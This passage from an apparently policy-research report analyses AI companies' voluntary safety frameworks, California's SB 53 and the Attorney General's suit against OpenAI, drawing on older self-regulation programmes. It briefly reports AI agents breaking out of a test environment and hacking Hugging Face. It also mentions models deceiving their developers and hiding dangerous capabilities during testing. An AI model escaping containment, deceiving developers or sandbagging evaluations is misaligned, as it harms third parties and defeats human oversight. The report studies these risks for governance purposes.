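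OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the safety report released with the model. Its tests and Safety Advisory Group had found no such autonomy, though the company acknowledged having no definitive way to measure it.

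The Midas Project answered that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, thought the wording was perfectly clear.

OpenAI's reading is reasonable as policy, because a model that can't work alone for long has fewer opportunities to sabotage anything. But OpenAI explained this condition only when it released the model, which weakens its defence. If the condition was new, SB 53 required a revised framework and a justification within 30 days, and if it was only a clarification, OpenAI could have put it in the framework before launch. The law excuses misleading statements made reasonably and in good faith, but that exception doesn't cover failing to follow a framework.

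The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and there is no publicly known official finding that any company broke its framework under SB 53. But the law meant that OpenAI had to defend its conduct as legal, when a year earlier it would have faced only embarrassment. Outsiders still depended on the Attorney General alone to take up the complaint.

### Incidents that the law missed

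In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that the state didn't think this met SB 53's threshold for mandatory reporting. All but one of the law's categories of critical incident require death, injury or the harm from a catastrophic risk. The other covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Late in the legislative process, legislators had narrowed some of these categories to incidents that caused actual harm.

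The following month, OpenAI called for SB 53 to go further, although it had lobbied against the law a year earlier. One expert told Fortune (2026) that stricter rules might also help OpenAI by hindering competitors.

On 15 November, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI. The Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. Even a ruling against OpenAI would establish that it breached its framework only if the court considered what the framework required.

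### What California can verify

SB 53 follows an approach that *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) called "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out the law, explains that companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies check their claims.

Many of the checks on companies don't exist yet. The legislature added mandatory outside evaluation to the bill in July 2025 but removed it before passage, so companies only have to disclose whether they used outside evaluators. The state receives regular summaries of the risks from in-house use, but the companies write them and the public can't see them. Singer and colleagues conclude that California needs stronger evaluation and better information about serious incidents. They also treat how detailed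 a framework should be as an open question, nearly a year after the law began requiring one.

On 18 November the state published recommendations for major changes to this system. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set baseline standards, companies would undergo independent testing throughout training and deployment, and officials could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state could also limit the use of AI to design its own successors.

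Gillian Hadfield, one of the four experts who advised on the report, had praised the Seoul pledge in 2024 for leaving room to adapt. Her two positions are compatible, because rules that leave companies free to experiment may suit an early period better than a later one.

These are still proposals. Newsom has signed laws to recognise independent verification organisations and register AI auditors, but the full registry isn't due until January 2029 (de Boer, *California Just Passed Two Major AI Laws*). CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026) reports a further bill to slow AI development. For now, California can punish a company for breaking its framework but has no routine, independent way to check whether it has.

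### Was the pledge a template for the law?

Supporters of the pledge can argue that it mattered even where companies kept it badly, because it gave legislators something to copy. SB 53 offers some support for this. Both the pledge and the law cover thresholds, safeguards, security and governance. The law's findings describe publishing frameworks as "an industry best practice" that major developers had adopted voluntarily, but add that not all of them report enough.

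But SB 53 doesn't mention Seoul. In *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, credits a working group that Newsom had convened. Wiener had introduced an earlier bill, SB 1047, in February 2024, three months before the summit. That bill already required a written safety protocol, but Newsom vetoed it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* calls SB 53 the "pared-down successor" to SB 1047.

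CSIS describes the process as coevolution. The same companies, researchers and campaigners worked on several texts between 2023 and 2025 and carried ideas from one to another. Yoshua Bengio, for instance, supported SB 1047 and later chaired a working group on the EU Code. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) also borrows, mainly from the Code and secondarily from companies' voluntary policies.

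The pledge probably helped most by spreading the use of safety frameworks, so legislators could present SB 53 as requiring what much of the industry already did. CSIS finds that modest bills close to industry practice became law while stricter ones failed. The pledge deserves only limited credit, however, because California adopted the paperwork that companies already accepted and left out the stopping rule.

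### Do fines reward vague promises?

Suppose xAI's 2025 limit of answering 5% of restricted questions were still in force, and xAI and a competitor each released a model that answered 6%. xAI would have broken its framework and could face a fine. If the competitor had promised only "appropriate" safeguards, it would probably not have broken its own framework, even if its model were more dangerous. A lawyer at either company would therefore have good reason to advise against publishing numerical limits.

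Tyler Johnston, founder of The Midas Project, described SB 53's requirements as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice". A company may change the plan as needed, as long as it doesn't violate the plan or lie about it. The law prohibits companies from omitting a required subject, but they can describe their approach to thresholds without saying what score would cross one.

There is less evidence that companies have become vaguer to avoid fines. OpenAI benefited from its framework's unclear wording in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, but it had published that framework in April 2025, months before SB 53 passed. Anthropic cited competition and ambiguous science, not liability, when it dropped its promise to pause. The fines, at most $1 million per violation, may also be too small to influence drafting much, although companies could worry more about a public lawsuit.

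*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the think tank AEI, argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group ARI, calls for agencies to set formal standards and hold companies to them. Requiring companies to state specific thresholds would be a smaller step than setting those standards. Each company could still choose its own tests and limits, and revise them if it gave reasons, but it couldn't reduce its legal risk by leaving them out.

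The EU Code already requires measurable tiers, though the public may never see them. California's SB 53 makes the frameworks public but doesn't require their thresholds to be measurable. Until a law requires thresholds to be both measurable and public, outsiders will often be unable to tell whether a company has crossed its own thresholds. The next revisions from xAI and Magic will show whether they keep the numbers in their frameworks. These two companies rely on numbers most heavily and would gain the most from removing them.

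## Why some frameworks bind and others do not

The signatories made the same promises in Seoul, and the largest of them now face the same laws, but their frameworks differ widely in how much they require. An earlier pledge had similarly uneven results. In 2023 the White House persuaded leading AI companies to make eight voluntary commitments, on subjects such as red-teaming, security for model weights and public reporting. Jennifer Wang and three colleagues measured how well sixteen companies had kept them in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*

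The researchers turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. A company got a point for each yes supported by documents it had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 76%. Much of the disagreement came from vague wording in the commitments. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%.

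Companies that signed early did better. The seven that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that signed that September averaged 45%. Members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, compared with 41% for everyone else.

These two patterns overlap almost entirely, because the July group consisted of the Forum's six members and Inflection AI. Inflection scored 37%, below the September average. One company can't settle whether signing early makes a company keep its commitments, but Inflection's score doesn't support that idea.

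The figures also do not show that joining the Forum improves conduct. One indicator gives companies credit for belonging to a body that shares information about risks, but that explains at most 3 of the roughly 33 percentage points between members and non-members. The members are also major AI developers, while some of the September signatories do little model development, so a promise to protect model weights hardly applies to them. Wang and colleagues suspect that the July signatories' existing practices fitted the commitments better. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so the July group's head start probably mattered little.

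All sixteen companies reported what their models can do, which also helps sell the models. Eleven scored zero on security for model weights. Some of the eleven may have good security they prefer not to describe, but the public can't distinguish them from companies that did nothing.

### Adopting a policy for appearance

A company can benefit from a promise without acting on it. The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan developed this idea in a 1977 article on formal structure as "myth and ceremony", and it became the basis for the theory of symbolic compliance. Delmas and Montes-Sancho (2009) explain the argument in *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality*.

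Organisations need legitimacy, meaning that regulators, customers and peers regard their behaviour as proper. They can gain it by adopting practices their industry considers proper, even if those practices do nothing for their work. If a practice would interfere with that work, managers can keep the policy on paper and let staff carry on as before. Organisation theorists call this gap between policy and practice decoupling. It is most likely when a company adopts a practice mainly to satisfy outsiders who press for it.

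Later researchers added a prediction about timing. In a study of civil service reform, the first organisations adopted the reforms because they needed them, and later ones because others had. Research on the quality standard ISO 9000 similarly found that the first companies to adopt it got better results than those that followed under outside pressure.

For the Seoul pledge, the theory predicts that the early frameworks constrain companies more than those written for the deadline. The average scores fit this prediction, but individual companies' scores fit it less well.

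### What happened in older voluntary programmes

The American chemical industry launched Responsible Care in 1989, five years after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands. Members of the industry's trade association had to adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to keep reducing waste, for example, but let each decide how much. Companies assessed their own progress every year, and the association had never expelled one for falling short. Safety frameworks give companies similar freedom.

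King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, studied 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. They added up each facility's emissions of 246 chemicals, weighted by toxicity, and compared the total with the amount expected for a facility of that size and type. Members of Responsible Care were dirtier than comparable non-members, and two analyses of improvement over time gave no sign that membership helped. In the main analysis, members improved more slowly than non-members. A stricter test, which controlled for fixed differences between firms, found no significant difference, but it relied only on firms that joined or left during the period.

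The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the same period. After 1990, however, improvement sped up among non-members but not among members, so the overall fall does not show that Responsible Care was the cause. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn attention to the companies outside it. They also warn that a shared code can act as a "smoke screen", because good and bad performers look alike once they have all made the same promise.

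The programme later became stricter, adding new management rules and a mandatory security programme with third-party verification by 2002, according to a defence of it quoted in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). King argues in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes discipline their members through pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation, and often use third parties to check compliance.

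Nuclear power had both. King and Lenox cite research by Joseph Rees, who concluded that an industry-run institute had been highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. The institute oversaw fewer companies than Responsible Care did, and regulation limited the competition between them. A government regulator could also act on the institute's findings. The institute twice passed its assessments to the regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown.

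The Climate Challenge programme provides the best older evidence on timing. American electricity companies set it up with the Department of Energy in the mid-1990s, hoping to avoid laws on greenhouse gases. Each utility chose its own target and could leave without penalty. Delmas and Montes-Sancho studied 132 large utilities. Of these, 62 signed at the launch ceremony in March 1995, 21 signed later and 49 never signed. They estimated how likely each utility was to join early or late, then tested whether this explained its carbon dioxide emissions per unit of electricity from 1996 to 2000.

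Delmas and Montes-Sancho found that early joiners reduced their emissions significantly more than non-participants, with a relative reduction of 14.1%. Late joiners did no better than non-participants. The relative reduction for all participants was 1.6%, which was not statistically significant. The direction is more reliable than the exact size, because a worked example in the paper implies a much larger cut.

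Early joiners differed from the other utilities before the programme began. They faced more political pressure in their states, spent more on dealing with regulators, were more visible, and were more likely to belong to the trade association. They had also invested more in pollution controls, whereas late joiners had invested less than the utilities that stayed out. The statistical method is meant to adjust for such differences, but joining early may still have mostly reflected a utility's situation.

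Four companies also joined the Seoul pledge late, after the summit. 01.AI and MiniMax have published no framework, and Magic and NVIDIA scored below the median in the assessment by Stelling and colleagues. This resembles the Climate Challenge result, but four companies is a very small sample, and six of the original sixteen haven't published a framework for severe risks either.

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied how the law affects whether companies do what they promise, using data from 1993 to 2003 on American industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act. Facilities were more likely to honour a commitment to regulate themselves if regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were also more likely to do so if they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of sanctions. Those with a poor compliance record were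 less likely to follow through.

Surveillance helps and threats don't, plausibly because a company that makes a promise under threat mainly wants the threat to go away, while regular inspection gives it a lasting reason to keep the promise. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can be useful but can't replace ordinary enforcement.

### AI has no equivalent of emissions data

King and Lenox could test Responsible Care because American factories above a certain size must report their toxic emissions every year, whether or not they have joined a voluntary programme. AI companies have no comparable measure, so nobody can calculate how much each company's framework has reduced catastrophic risk. Catastrophes are also so rare that a company with a careful policy and a company with an empty one can both report that none has happened.

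Disasters are also rare in the chemical industry, and King and Lenox point out that accidents therefore reveal little about a firm's performance. They used routine emissions instead. AI companies have routine data that might serve a similar purpose, such as how often attackers get past a model's safeguards or how quickly staff fix the flaws. But the companies run different tests and mostly choose which results to publish.

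The chemical companies' emissions reports were useful because the law required members and non-members to report the same chemicals every year. Those companies reported their own emissions too, so independent measurement isn't the main difference. A law could require AI companies to run a common set of safeguard tests and publish the results. A company could train its models to do well on tests it knew about, but the results would still allow comparisons that are impossible now.

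Stelling and colleagues describe two further difficulties. Older industries improved safety gradually by learning from accidents, which is a poor method if the first serious accident might be irreversible. An AI model might also hide dangerous capabilities during testing, a problem that doesn't arise when measuring carbon dioxide.

There are also too few companies for the statistical methods used to study factories and utilities. Researchers can compare the texts of twelve frameworks and a few model releases. Such comparisons can show that an explanation is incomplete, but not how much of the difference between frameworks it accounts for.

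### Six explanations and four awkward cases

Anthropic, Google DeepMind, G42 and Mistral are particularly useful for testing explanations, because each of them fits some and resists others.

| Possible explanation | Case that supports it | Case that resists it |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that already cared moved first | Anthropic published before anyone asked | G42 was late but has firmer governance than Google DeepMind |
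| Companies near dangerous capabilities needed a working policy | Anthropic used its policy when it released Claude Opus 4 | G42 wrote a strong policy without leading the field |
| Outside experts helped with drafting | G42 had help from SaferAI | Google DeepMind has plenty of expertise but names no decision-maker |
| Peers and staff were watching | Anthropic faced public criticism when it changed its policy | Mistral published nothing despite public criticism |
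| Competition made promises costly to keep | Anthropic dropped its promise to pause | Google DeepMind stopped naming its councils, which would cost little |
| The threat of law gave promises weight | Google DeepMind added risks that the EU Code covers | Anthropic dropped its promise after SB 53 took effect |

### Did the companies that cared move first?

Anthropic fits this explanation well. It published the first framework and started building stronger safeguards before it had a model that needed them. The early joiners of the Climate Challenge had also invested in pollution controls before they signed.

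Google DeepMind fits this pattern less well. It had taken part in the earlier voluntary efforts and published its framework before the Seoul summit, yet seven companies that published later, including G42, scored higher on governance.

Companies' safety policy scores in 2023 were a poor guide to the quality of their later frameworks. The Bletchley review scored six companies that year, and their order should have stayed much the same if the companies that cared most about safety in 2023 went on to write the best frameworks. Anthropic was first both times, but Meta rose from last to third of the six in the scores by Stelling and colleagues, and Google DeepMind fell from joint second to fourth. This is a rough test, because the two reviews measured different things and some movement was likely.

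Outsiders also can't easily observe whether a company cares. They usually judge this by what the company publishes and does, so they can't then use that judgment to explain the same behaviour. Short and Toffel had a better measure because the facilities they studied already had compliance records. AI companies had almost no such records in 2023. They are now building a record, which includes model cards that Google and xAI published late.

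### Did some companies need a policy that worked?

A company whose models might soon help someone make a weapon has a practical use for a framework, because its staff need to know which tests to run, what safeguards to prepare and who can approve a release. The theory associates this kind of real need with early adopters, and that need probably explains a lot about Anthropic and OpenAI. Both had to decide in 2025 whether a model required stronger protections, and both had a procedure for deciding.

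This explanation could also cover Mistral, as the opposite case, if its models were too weak to need such a policy, but the company's own claims about Mistral Large 4 suggest otherwise.

G42 is a more serious problem for the explanation, because it isn't one of the leading developers but its thresholds and stopping rule are among the clearest. Google DeepMind, which is a leading developer, leaves more to its own discretion. A pressing need therefore explains companies' conduct better than it explains their frameworks. A company can write an excellent policy for a situation it doesn't expect to face soon, but it is unlikely to build expensive filters for that situation.

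A company close to a threshold has the strongest reason to make its framework workable, but also to loosen it. Anthropic changed several definitions and security rules shortly before or after they became relevant to a model.

### Did outside experts make the difference?

SaferAI helped write G42's framework, and this outside advice may well have contributed to the provisions on a governance board and external audits.

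A shortage of expertise can't be the main reason other frameworks are weaker. Any company writing one in late 2024 could have copied from the three early frameworks or from METR's list of their common elements. Google DeepMind doesn't need outside expertise to say which of its own committees approves a release. Mistral has also had the EU Code to work from.

Responsible Care also gives reasons for doubt. Its codes described good practice in detail, and the trade association held workshops and thousands of meetings where companies could learn from one another. King and Lenox expected that sharing knowledge might help the worst performers most, but they found no sign that members improved faster than non-members. Advice is probably useful to a company that already wants a strong policy, but it gives other companies no reason to want one.

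### Did it help that peers and staff were watching?

Frontier Model Forum members scored highly, and members of the trade association were more likely to join the Climate Challenge early. Both patterns are consistent with peer pressure. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies respond to public assessments, particularly when their reputation affects recruitment or relations with regulators. That would apply to Anthropic if, as critics argued, it had used its policy to recruit people who cared about safety.

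Despite scrutiny, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause. The scrutiny may have affected how it did so, since a company with less attentive critics could have changed the text quietly. Mistral has published no framework despite public criticism. Google, a founding member of the Forum, published its model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro late. G42 wasn't a member at the end of 2024, shortly before it published its framework.

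Public pressure may be better at getting companies to join a programme than to carry it out. Nine months after the Climate Challenge began, a nonprofit put the utility Virginia Power on a list of the worst polluters, partly because it hadn't joined. Virginia Power could have answered that criticism by signing, without cutting emissions. The Seoul deadline created a similar incentive, because journalists could easily check whether a company had published a document but needed much longer to judge its quality.

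There is little evidence about staff pressure in particular. Anthropic and OpenAI have published whistleblowing policies and have the strongest frameworks, but a company that takes safety seriously might produce both. A better test would compare how often staff at different companies raise concerns and what happens afterwards, but companies don't publish enough for outsiders to do that.

### Did competition weaken the promises?

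Anthropic gave competition as a main reason for dropping its promise to pause. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also let competitors' models influence which safeguards they require. G42 fits this explanation too, because it isn't racing to build the most capable model and so loses less by promising to stop. The nuclear industry's programme worked well, and regulation partly protected its members from competition with one another.

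If competition is responsible, we would expect companies to weaken the promises that most threaten their competitive position and keep or extend those that threaten it less. Anthropic and Google DeepMind roughly fit this pattern. Both loosened their rules on pausing, which could make a company fall behind its rivals, while adding reports or risk categories, which carry much less of that risk.

Rivals would gain very little from knowing which committee approves a release, so competition doesn't explain why Google DeepMind stopped naming its internal councils. Competition might explain more in the case of Mistral, which competes partly by releasing model weights. A short document about governance would hardly affect Mistral's business, but a rule on when to withhold weights could restrict it.

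Companies also have some choice under competitive pressure. Anthropic decided to delay its next training run when the race was much closer than when it first promised to pause. And because competition is a convenient excuse, a company's own account of its motives isn't enough to show that competition made it drop a promise. Better evidence would be the company restoring that promise after a rival slowed down.

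### Did the threat of law give promises weight?

Older programmes suggest that the law matters, but in more than one way. A regulator backed the nuclear industry's institute and could use its findings. The utilities that joined the Climate Challenge early and cut their emissions faced more political pressure than the others. But the industry had created that programme to make legislation unnecessary, and the programme as a whole did not significantly reduce emissions. The threat of a law can therefore encourage companies to look responsible without making them change much.

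Google DeepMind's 2025 revision, which added risks that the EU Code covers, is the best supporting case among the four companies. Mistral may be another, if it has written a framework for the EU. G42 is harder to explain this way. It made firm promises before the duties in either the Code or SB 53 began, so it must have had other reasons.

Anthropic's dropped promise is the clearest exception to this explanation, because the company withdrew it less than two months after SB 53 took effect. The promise was in Anthropic's voluntary policy, and the law strengthened only the commitments it covered. Even for those commitments, Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what would count as a violation.

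California's conditions are also nearly the opposite of those Short and Toffel found most favourable. The facilities that kept their commitments had often made them without an explicit threat, and regulators watched them closely afterwards. California threatens companies with fines but doesn't routinely inspect them. If the finding carries over to AI, regular inspections would do more to make companies follow their frameworks than higher fines alone.
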